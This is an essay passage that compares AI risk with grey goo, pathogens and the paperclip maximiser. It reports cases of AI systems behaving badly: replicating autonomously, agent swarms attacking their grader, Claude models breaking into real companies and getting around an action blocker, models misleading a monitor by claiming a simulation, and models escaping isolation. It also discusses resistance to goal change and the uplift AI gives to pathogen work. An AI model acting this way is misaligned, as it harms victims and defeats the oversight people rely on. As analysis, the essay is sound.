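Another objection is that the goo could kill all living things without first converting all of their matter. In McCluskey (2000), *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, the goo converts only 10 per cent of the living matter it reaches and stores the rest in a "stomach" for later. Everything still dies, but the destruction spreads about ten times as fast as the heat calculation suggests. McCluskey thought the limit should depend on the least energy needed to kill, which Freitas had not calculated.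 McCluskey also mentioned AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as cases in which early detection was not enough to prevent great harm.

The argument about warning applies to anything that grows exponentially. Suppose it doubles every d seconds, people notice it at size n, and they can no longer stop it once it reaches size N. Then

warning = d × log₂(N/n).

Better detection gives people only a little more time to respond. A sensor that finds the goo when it is a tenth of the size adds only 3.3 doublings, or five and a half minutes if each doubling takes 100 seconds. Halving the goo's growth rate doubles the time people have, however good their sensors are.

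In one of Freitas's scenarios, solar-powered replicators floating in the air multiply exponentially until they block their own sunlight, about two days after release. Existing instruments would probably detect them once they had dimmed the sunlight by 1 per cent, about three and a half hours before they blocked it. His proposed fleet of net-carrying robots would need about a day to sweep the atmosphere once. Freitas thought faster filters and more sensitive dust monitors were possible. The defenders could also catch up once growth was no longer exponential, but by then the replicators would have blocked the sunlight.

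### Why nobody needs to build grey goo

Drexler himself came to regard grey goo as a distraction. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argues that useful nanotechnology doesn't need machines that can survive in the wild. A nanofactory could hold its machines in fixed positions and depend on its owner for power and raw materials. One factory could make another, so manufacturing capacity could still grow exponentially, but the factories couldn't move, feed on their surroundings or gradually mutate.

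In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) compared such a factory to a desktop printer. It would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of free-living machines, so nobody would have an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. He wished he had described nanotechnology this way sooner and had chosen a less catchy name for the danger. Physical law does not forbid grey goo, so someone could still build it deliberately. But he thought the main danger was what people competing with one another would choose to do with powerful technologies, rather than an accident with nanomachines.

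This greatly weakens the case for Joy's fear that a simple laboratory accident could start grey goo. Freitas also thought a machine able to eat the biosphere was very unlikely to arise by accident, because it would need long and deliberate design. This is a weaker answer to Finney, whose attacker wants to cause harm and would be willing to do the engineering.

Molecular manufacturing remains mostly theoretical. Researchers can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope and fold DNA into small moving devices, but nobody has built a nanofactory or a general-purpose assembler, let alone a replicator that gathers materials from its surroundings.

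### What AI copies, and what the copies need

An AI model, by contrast, is already easy to copy. A computer can make an exact copy of the model's file of numbers and the software that runs it. People normally give the instruction, but in the past two years researchers have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves on their own.

The results have changed quickly. In September 2025, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models and found significant obstacles to lasting self-replication. By May 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had reported that three freely downloadable models copied themselves onto other vulnerable test machines, and that the copies then did the same.

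In October two Anthropic researchers, Zhou and Freeman (2026), warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that still smaller models might be only months from spreading across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. They expect that such a replicator would be hard to shut down, since it would have no central point, but might take days to double. Their estimate of months assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the reply that the tests didn't show self-replication, because they were simplified and the controlling model ran elsewhere. This criticism of those tests is fair, but it doesn't apply to Palisade's result, in which larger models did complete the cycle.

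A model that can copy itself won't necessarily do so. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) found that models equally good at copying themselves could pose very different risks, and that the risk depended heavily on the situation. Grey goo is different because it copies itself whenever it can.

Grey goo could get carbon and energy from any forest or field, whereas AI needs chips and electricity, which people make, own and pay for. In January 2026 Amodei predicted that by about 2027 a single cluster of computers would be able to run millions of AI instances at superhuman speed, as Fortune (2026) reported. How many instances can run depends on the hardware. Loading another copy is quick, but if the chips are already busy, the new copy can run only by slowing or displacing an old one.

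AI copying therefore reaches its limit much earlier than copying in the grey goo scenario. A company with a useful model already runs about as many copies as its customers will pay for and its chips can handle. Building another datacentre raises that limit, and companies have an incentive to do so because they expect to make money, whereas nobody would have a similar incentive to help grey goo spread.

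An AI that escaped onto other people's machines would instead be limited by how many it could enter and run on. If it doubled every three days, it would take 30 doublings, or about three months, to spread from one device to a billion. Goo that doubled every 100 seconds would complete the same number of doublings in 50 minutes. If defenders noticed the AI at 1 per cent of its final size, they would have about 20 days before it reached that size. They could repair many devices in that time, though owners often leave cheap ones unrepaired for years.

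They might not notice it that early, because AI growth can be much harder to see than the growth of goo. All goo gives off heat, and the largest datacentres do too, but a small model on a television box uses little power. Even the people running the machines can be slow to find out or to tell others. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and a colleague recount that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, and that the company did not give even a partial account until the end of July. An increase in a model's abilities is harder still to detect from outside, because it may produce no extra heat, so somebody has to test for it.

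Finally, an AI can plan. A replicator that Finney's attacker had programmed to eat wood would keep eating wood even after defenders learned how to stop it. Zhou and Freeman point out that AI, unlike ordinary malicious software, could work out how to use a kind of device it had not met before. It would be more like an animal that can learn to eat new foods than a bacterium with a narrow diet. An AI might also keep its numbers down to avoid detection, as the goo in the 20-month case did, but without a designer having to think of it first.

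### Copying and improving are different kinds of growth

The replicators in Freitas's two-hour calculation multiply without improving, and they all face the same shortage of carbon and the same problem with heat. An AI that improves itself might change the limits on its own growth. If a datacentre can run a million copies of a model, copying alone stops there, but software that halves the computing power each copy needs would let the same datacentre run two million. Improvement might also make each copy more capable without increasing the number of copies.

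Copying and improvement can reinforce each other, because more copies can do more research. A simple equation shows what the outcome depends on. Let S be the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a given chip, and suppose that AI does all the research on improving it, with a fixed supply of chips:

dS/dt = k × Sᵃ

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent a is higher if better software speeds up research a lot, and lower if each improvement is harder to find than the last. When a is 1, S doubles at regular intervals, like goo that hasn't yet reached its heat limit. When a is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. When a is above 1, each doubling takes less time, until something outside the equation, such as a lack of computing power for experiments, stops the runaway growth.

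Nobody knows the value of *a*, and AI companies give conflicting accounts of how much AI is speeding up their research. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei attributed the faster progress since the summer mainly to AI's work on its own successors. Three months earlier, he had noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could barely write a sensible line of code four years before, but now did most of the programming at the largest AI developers.

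AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of the changes. The following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

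Part of the disagreement is probably because writing code is only one step in research. A company can automate nearly all its programming and still speed up its research much less than that suggests, if experiments take as long as ever and a person still has to choose among the results. The reports are good evidence that AI now contributes to its own improvement, but they don't establish that *a* is above 1, which a runaway would require.

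Copying could also lead to improvement through evolution. If copies vary and the better ones leave more offspring, the population improves without anyone doing research. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can reproduce and evolve in this way and can adapt to narrow niches. For a large model, reproducing by teaching its offspring is still technically and economically infeasible. Unlike any organism, language models can also reduce their own mutation rate to zero, which would make their copies identical and might stop this kind of improvement.

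### The warning about swarms

The nearest AI equivalent of grey goo is a warning in Amodei's September essay. His example was the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei says individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the system grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to 12 months a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers), at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

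Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that security specialists disagreed about this. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, since they would only have to compromise a few widely used software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considered a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to explain the steps. Brown and Duguid had made much the same complaint about Joy. Moreover, the OpenAI agents had misbehaved during a hacking test in which their safety classifiers were switched off.

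Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised the objection most relevant to the comparison with goo. An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run on other people's devices, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. Lee called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company can cut it off, and if it uses a free one, somebody has to pay for the computing.

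Lee's argument works well for the most capable models, which need expensive hardware that its owners watch closely. It is weaker for a small model that runs on hijacked devices, whose owners unknowingly pay for the electricity. Such a model is also slower and less capable, so for now an AI replicator faces a trade-off that goo did not. A model small enough to hide almost anywhere is probably not capable enough to defeat a determined defence, and one that is capable enough can run in relatively few places.

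That trade-off isn't permanent, because developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models. Zhou and Freeman's forecast depends on this continuing. Amodei's date is hard to assess because he did not explain in detail how the takeover would happen. His warning is more convincing as a reason to expect serious disruption than as a forecast that a swarm will control the whole internet by a particular month. Such disruption could still do great damage without coming close to destroying the biosphere.

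### Can developers leave the danger out?

Phoenix and Drexler's answer to grey goo was to leave out the dangerous ability, and AI developers can partly do the same. They can train a model not to copy itself without permission, restrict what it can access, and guard the file that contains it. These measures work best while the developer controls the model, and much less well once anyone can download and alter it.

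The underlying ability is harder to remove. As far as anyone knows, nobody designed the models in Palisade's test to replicate. They could do it because they were good at programming and operating computers, which are skills developers train models to have. A coding agent that could not install and run software on an unfamiliar machine would be a worse product. Runaway nanomachines would require a special and difficult project with no commercial purpose, but AI's ability to copy itself can arise from work that companies already pay for.

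This is even more true of AI that improves AI. Grey goo is a useful warning that exponential growth can leave very little time between the first clear sign of trouble and the point when nobody can stop the growth. But grey goo would be mindless, and engineers could avoid it by choosing a better design. Developers who want AI to do research are seeking the very ability that could make its growth hard to control, and they can't remove that ability without giving up much of what they hope to gain.

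## Engineered pandemics: is AI dangerous in the way a pathogen is?

Pathogens, the viruses, bacteria and other agents that cause disease, already copy themselves and have killed enormous numbers of people. Comparing AI with a pathogen therefore starts from much better evidence than comparing it with grey goo. But people who make the comparison may be thinking of how a disease spreads, how many people it kills, or how laboratories contain dangerous agents.

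### Spread, severity and containment

Joy feared self-copying above all, and was concerned here with spread. He worried that an army, a terrorist or a careless laboratory would produce a real *White Plague*, and said people were lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

The best-known later comparison is about severity. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that preventing extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

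The sentence doesn't explain how AI would kill people or how likely that is, so someone could sign it and still think that AI behaves nothing like a disease. It calls for similar attention without claiming a similar danger, though the press release's headline went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Past pandemics can't show that extinction is a danger either, since humanity survived them all, including the Black Death.

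Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, added that people should set up safeguards for AI early, because the public had ignored pandemics before COVID-19. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, uses the same pandemic to argue against rushed regulation, and thinks existing laws, modified where necessary, can deal with AI. Both arguments are about how people respond to a threat, so they are little help in understanding the threat itself.

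The third use of the comparison concerns containment. In September 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, "modeled loosely" on the American biosafety levels for laboratories. Biosafety level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for agents such as the Ebola virus, which scientists handle in sealed laboratories, often wearing suits with their own air supply. Anthropic's level 1 covered systems such as a chess program, and its level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left level 4 and above undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

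### Why partial measures can end an outbreak

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. In a simple model,

R = contacts per day × chance of infecting each contact × days infectious × share of contacts who can still catch the disease.

Suppose each infected person meets ten people a day, has a 5 per cent chance of infecting each, stays infectious for six days, and nobody is immune. Then R is 3. One case leads to three, then nine, and the tenth round of infection produces about 59,000 new cases.

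Below one, the same multiplication works in reverse. If R is 0.9, a thousand cases lead to 900, then 810, and so on. The total, including the first thousand, is

1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 10,000.

That is still a lot of illness, but the outbreak ends, even though each infected person still infects close to one other on average. Health officials can therefore stop an outbreak without preventing every infection, as long as they get R below one and keep it there.

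They can do this with several measures that would each fail alone. Suppose masks reduce the chance of infection by 40 per cent, people have 40 per cent fewer contacts, and earlier isolation shortens the infectious period by 20 per cent. R falls from 3 to

3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.86.

Masks alone would have left R at 1.8. Vaccination reduces the last term in the formula. If R starts at 3 and a vaccine blocks infection completely, vaccinating just over two thirds of people brings R below 1.

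### Does AI have such a threshold?

An AI that copies itself onto other people's computers would have an almost exact equivalent of R: the number of other machines each compromised machine infects before someone cleans it or switches it off. If defenders got that number below one, the copies would die out even if nobody could find them all. Joy's comparison works well here, though R would be less stable than for a disease, because one copy might find a new software flaw and share it with the others, which would push R back above one.

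Most other dangers from AI don't work like this. A criminal who uses AI to commit fraud doesn't infect other criminals. A company that blocks half of such attempts prevents roughly half of the harm. That is well worth doing, but no level of blocking makes the remaining attempts die out on their own.

A single very capable system could also do great damage without making any copies. Suppose a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 attempts to escape, and that one success is enough for disaster. If a model makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

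1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

A 99 per cent reduction in transmission, by contrast, would end an outbreak of measles, one of the most contagious diseases known. The calculation is too pessimistic if staff notice a failed attempt and shut the model down, so detection helps more here than a slightly stronger barrier would.

Self-improvement also has a threshold, the point at which growth becomes runaway. Officials can estimate R by counting cases, but AI companies have trouble even defining the quantity they should watch. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains a threshold meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which the company admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July 2026 it decided that steady overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Applying this rule requires estimating how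 fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

Anthropic used to treat a model's ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind didn't require the stricter safeguards. This is consistent with the comparison with disease, since many viruses replicate very well and cause nothing worse than a cold.

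### Manheim's objection and the replies

In a short 2024 post, *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim, a researcher who has worked on both pandemics and AI, argued that the differences between them are much more important than the similarities.

Manheim first compares what each hazard can attack. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change little, have evolved defences over a very long time and are heavily researched. AI could do harm through insecure computers, courts, governments, power grids or markets, few of which have comparable defences.

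He also thinks people are much better prepared for disease than for AI. Health systems can redirect staff and money to an outbreak, laboratories have greatly reduced their accident rate over decades, and a treaty bans biological weapons. He estimated that at most a few thousand people were working on AI risks, with perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

Doctors and laboratories have rules about which diseases to report and to whom. Scientists generally accept safety rules because they would be among the first to fall ill. In AI, Manheim found no agreement on what companies should report, nobody to receive the reports, and many researchers who opposed any safeguards.

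The last of these points is somewhat dated, since several governments now require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Manheim's argument still supports more caution, because if he is right, AI is harder to defend against than disease and people have done less to prepare for it. The differences he describes also weaken the hope that methods developed for disease will work on AI.

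One reader of the post objected that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems. Manheim answered that other hosts have much the same defences as humans. Another reader doubted that immunology is well understood, because immunologists often can't say in advance whether a new vaccine will make the body attack itself. Manheim granted the uncertainty but replied that scientists know how to find out through laboratory tests and then trials, even if that is expensive. Nobody has an equally reliable way to establish that an AI system is safe before people use it.

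The best objection was that it makes no sense to ask whether the differences in this or any other analogy outweigh the similarities in general. The reader who raised it noted that he and Manheim have very similar hearts but may have very different tastes in films. He also defended comparisons as a way of teaching. For example, hobbyists can safely invent programming languages but shouldn't invent viruses, and someone can use that contrast to introduce the reasons for grouping AI with viruses.

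This objection is right, and Manheim came close to accepting it. He offered to soften the title to say that biorisk is "often" an unhelpful analogy, or that it is misleading as a general one. He was also willing to say that COVID-19 shows the value of acting early against exponential growth, or that states may pursue AI, as they pursued biological weapons, without appreciating what would happen if it escaped their control. But he still rejected the claim that AI "needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". His warning remains useful because people do argue from one real similarity to a whole system of regulation.

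### Five differences that affect policy

**How well people understand the hazard.** The genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters and would fit on about ten printed pages. Scientists can read all of it but still can't reliably predict from the sequence alone how a new variant will spread. Similarly, AI developers can read every number in a model's much longer file but can't reliably predict from those numbers alone how the model will behave. Unlike a virus, an AI model might also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested.

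Viruses change through random mutation, and the variants that spread best become more common, which can defeat a vaccine. An AI agent, unlike a virus, can work out why an attempt failed and try something else. When Anthropic tested how its Claude Mythos 5 model reacted to a program that blocks dangerous actions, the model often tried to get round the block with a similar action. Its attempts were fairly simple, and the program usually blocked them again.

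Most people who survive an infection gain some protection, and doctors can often treat those who fall ill. Software patches play a similar role for computers and usually work faster. Nothing comparable exists for a public that has been misled or a government that has come to depend on a faulty AI system.

With a few exceptions, such as weakened viruses in vaccines, nobody benefits from letting a dangerous pathogen out of the laboratory, so biosafety rules can aim to contain it permanently. AI developers build models to release them, and a rule that kept every capable model inside the laboratory would deny access to the doctors, programmers and students who want to use it. Laboratory containment is a useful precedent for testing a new AI system, but it gives little guidance on who should be allowed to use the system afterwards.

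If a model runs only on a company's own computers, the company can switch it off within minutes, which nobody can do with an epidemic. Once people have downloaded a model, however, it is harder to eliminate than many diseases. Vaccination could remove smallpox from nature because the virus needed a constant supply of new human hosts, but a copied file can sit on a disk for years and still work as well as before.

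### When the containment failed

The comparison with laboratory containment had a practical test when Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the break-ins on 30 July, and the company found a fourth incident in August. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but the test machines, set up by the outside company Irregular, were connected to the internet by mistake. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the cybersecurity safeguards in its released products.

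In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it within an hour, and the model used stolen passwords to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

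Escapes from biological laboratories are a fair comparison. Two well-documented escapes are the anthrax release from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and the SARS infections at a Beijing institute in 2004.

| | Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Beijing, 2004 | Claude incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Staff reportedly ran the plant without an exhaust filter | Researchers apparently handled live virus that they thought they had killed | Test machines had an internet connection that nobody had checked |
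| Who noticed | Local doctors, while officials blamed bad meat | Hospital staff, after a nurse fell ill | Anthropic, when it reviewed old records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident |
| What harm followed | At least 66 deaths | Nine infections and one death | Break-ins, stolen passwords and data, and deleted records |

The closest match is with Beijing. In both cases, people took fewer precautions because they relied on a barrier they had not tested. Biological laboratories have learned to check their barriers routinely, for instance by testing filters and airflow. Anthropic drew much the same lesson and listed measures that could have helped, including checking every route to the internet before a test begins and watching the tests live. This part of the comparison with biosafety has held up well.

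The harm was far smaller than in the biological cases, but harder to notice. People dying of anthrax go to hospital, whereas a company may not know that anyone has copied its data. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the break-in. The fourth incident, in January, went unnoticed for about seven months. The software library's automatic defences did remove the harmful package within an hour, though nobody there knew that an AI was responsible. After the fourth discovery, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

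The incidents also differ from laboratory leaks in that the damage in 2026 depended heavily on how each model behaved once it was out, whereas anthrax spores act the same way wherever they land. In July the company mainly blamed the faulty set-up and thought the models had arguably been reasonable to believe that everything was simulated. In its September assessment, it withdrew much of that excuse, finding that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

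The September conclusion rests on experiments as well as on the models' written reasoning. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack, after editing the record to make it less plausible that the attack was simulated. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause real harm, but it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for two newer models. The research model that had stopped of its own accord probably did so by chance, since it usually continued when researchers reran the attack.

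When they can, biologists work with weakened strains that would do little damage if they escaped. An AI developer would like an equivalent, a model that stays harmless if containment fails, but cannot yet verify that it has one. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. The company had also left some relevant exercises out of the model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now calls the omission a mistake.

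An AI model's statements can mislead the software that monitors it, a problem with no parallel in containing a pathogen in a laboratory. Anthropic tested a monitoring program that reads a model's records afterwards and looks for sabotage or recklessness. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the figure rose to about 50 per cent. Other monitors did better, and one that the company had recently built to stop such escapes as they happen caught them reliably.

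Proper isolation would not always have been enough either. OpenAI's models, whose escape prompted Anthropic's review, got out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Unlike a virus, which can leave only through an opening that already exists, a model can search for one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions. That case isn't comparable to a leak, because no containment failed.

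These incidents support strict containment during tests but indicate that containment is not enough on its own. They are weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. Each of the four Claude incidents involved one model pursuing the task it had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or to work with other agents. The company calls them "warning shots", which seems right if developers use them to correct faults before models become more capable.

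### Why the safety levels became looser

Biosafety levels work partly because the danger of a known pathogen changes slowly. Officials can assign Ebola to level 4 based on decades of illness and death, and laboratory staff then know which precautions to take. Anthropic recognised in 2023 that the biosafety system was "relatively stable" and that its own system for AI would need frequent correction.

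By 2026 the differences had caused trouble. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, it explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high either. The company had applied its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, but found it much harder to persuade other companies and governments to act on such uncertain evidence.

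The rewritten policy no longer prescribes a fixed list of controls for future levels, which Anthropic now considers "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is low. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic also dropped its pledge to stop training if a model's abilities far outstripped safety research, partly because competitors would not stop. A flexible argument suits a changing technology better than a checklist, but it is also easier to weaken under commercial pressure. A laboratory would inspire little confidence if it could rewrite its own biosafety rules whenever a rival moved faster.

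### AI as a help in making pathogens

AI could also increase the danger of an engineered pandemic directly, by helping someone make a pathogen. It wouldn't have to resemble a pathogen to do this, just as a lathe doesn't have to resemble a gun to help someone make one. Evidence that AI gives such help has to come from comparing what people can do with it and without it.

At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Hooker, 2024) reviewed the research and found it immature and often speculative. The available studies suggested that neither chatbots nor specialised biological software posed an immediate risk. Larger studies have since appeared, and models have improved a great deal.

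In the most realistic study, conducted in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little experience tasks related to making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes it as the largest public trial of its kind. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result.

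Only nine people succeeded in all, too few to reveal a modest effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't exclude a smaller effect that would matter if many people tried.

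*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in computer-based work. Novices attempted eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

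These results are compatible, because answering a question correctly is easier than carrying out the answer in a laboratory. Many people have attributed the laboratory result to "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that comes only from experience. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations with the models and found that frequent wrong advice from the models was another cause. Models from 2026 gave better advice, which makes the trial less reassuring about AI today. This doesn't show that novices would now succeed, since they can still make mistakes at the bench when following good advice.

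The biosecurity group SecureBio, which worked on that reanalysis, also doubts that inexperience is much of a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The low completion rates in Active Site's trial suggest that those skills are not trivial, though someone determined to cause harm could train for longer than the participants did.

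Studies of novices also leave out people who already have the skills. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The five biological cases involved scientists, according to Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). Gounder, a physician, stresses that Anthropic intervened voluntarily and that the law provides no equivalent protection. The cases are evidence that trained people seek AI's help with risky research, but they don't show how much the help mattered or how many similar requests other companies received.

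None of these measurements comes close to giving the probability of an attack, as *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) discusses. An attacker would also need a motive, materials, somewhere to work and a way to avoid discovery, and tests of biological knowledge measure none of these. Attacks have been very rare: Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Better technical help will add few attacks if they are rare mainly because few people want to commit them, but it could add many if the people who want to can't. Nobody knows how much each reason contributes, and one successful attack with a contagious agent could kill more people than all previous attacks together.

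Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* found that experts still disagree about how worried to be. In it, Manheim says that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing". A chatbot that coaches a novice needs different controls from a specialised program that helps an expert design a new protein. AI could also speed up biology as a whole, bringing forward both dangerous discoveries and the vaccines to deal with them.

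Some of the most useful precautions don't depend on settling these questions. *AI and Biorisk*, from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that attention to AI alone may distract from existing gaps in biosecurity. Companies that make DNA to order could stop a dangerous purchase by screening every order and customer, whether the buyer learned what to ask for from a chatbot, a textbook or a university course.

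## The paperclip maximiser: would a capable AI pursue one goal without limit?

The paperclip maximiser is dangerous because of its goal, whereas grey goo and pathogens are dangerous because they multiply. The story reached academic readers through Bostrom's 2003 conference paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which mentions paperclips in only two short passages. In one, Bostrom warns against assuming that an AI would have human motives. He thinks a superintelligence could serve humanity without wanting to free itself, but could also have the sole goal of making "as many paperclips as possible" and resist any attempt to change that goal.

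In the other passage, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing an AI's goals. As a result, its goal is to make paperclips, and it turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Nobody in the paper asks for paperclips. The factory managers who give an AI a careless order come from later versions of the story.

Bostrom also explained why the AI would resist a change of goal. If its only goal is X, and it expects that switching to Y would make X less likely, it has reason not to switch. He found this partly reassuring, because a friendly superintelligence would have the same reason to stay friendly. He doubted the argument applied to people, who have competing drives and often no identifiable top goal. He therefore recommended building superintelligence with one explicit top goal, which is not how developers build the leading AI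 models today.

### Who had the idea, and what it was meant to teach

Eliezer Yudkowsky had referred in passing to an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips in a message to the Extropians' mailing list on 11 March 2003, more than four months before Bostrom's conference. Yudkowsky remembers writing an earlier and fuller version, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, apparently without success. Bostrom must have written his paper some time before he presented it, and the two men knew each other's work, so the dates don't show who thought of paperclips first.

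They drew different lessons from the example. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, records Yudkowsky's later statement that he had not meant the example as a story about a bad instruction. In his version, people try to give the AI a quite different goal, but the AI internally develops one that looks completely arbitrary to them. The entry's new name refers to tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips, which nobody would ask an AI to make.

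Researchers call a badly specified goal outer misalignment, and a goal that nobody chose inner misalignment. Suppose a company wants an AI to help its customers and trains it to earn high ratings from them. If the AI learns to flatter people because flattery raises its ratings, the company chose a poor measure. Now suppose the ratings measured helpfulness perfectly, but the most helpful answers in training also happened to be the longest. The AI might learn to pursue length, and no improvement to the ratings would have revealed this. The company would need a way to find out what the AI had learned to pursue, which is harder than writing better instructions.

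### The four premises

Both versions of the story rely on the same four premises:

1. Intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable AI could have almost any goal.
2. Most goals give an AI a reason to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off.
3. The AI maximises. It always takes the action with the highest expected score and never treats a result as good enough.
4. The AI is powerful enough to succeed even when people try to stop it.

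The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. The psychologist Steven Pinker has come close to stating it while arguing against fears of AI. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quotes him as saying that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker concludes that intelligent robots would have no reason to depose their masters, since the desire to dominate comes from the evolution of certain primates. This is a good reply to fears of a resentful or power-hungry robot, but the paperclip maximiser has no desire to dominate anyone, and takes resources and resists shutdown only to make paperclips.

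How much an AI gains from extra resources depends on its goal. The reading-group guide points out that short time horizons, aversion to risk and goals that need few resources all make large investments in acquiring more less attractive. An AI that must deliver a cup of coffee within five minutes would only lose time by building a chip factory. It would still have a reason to avoid being switched off during those five minutes, but no reason to take over the world.

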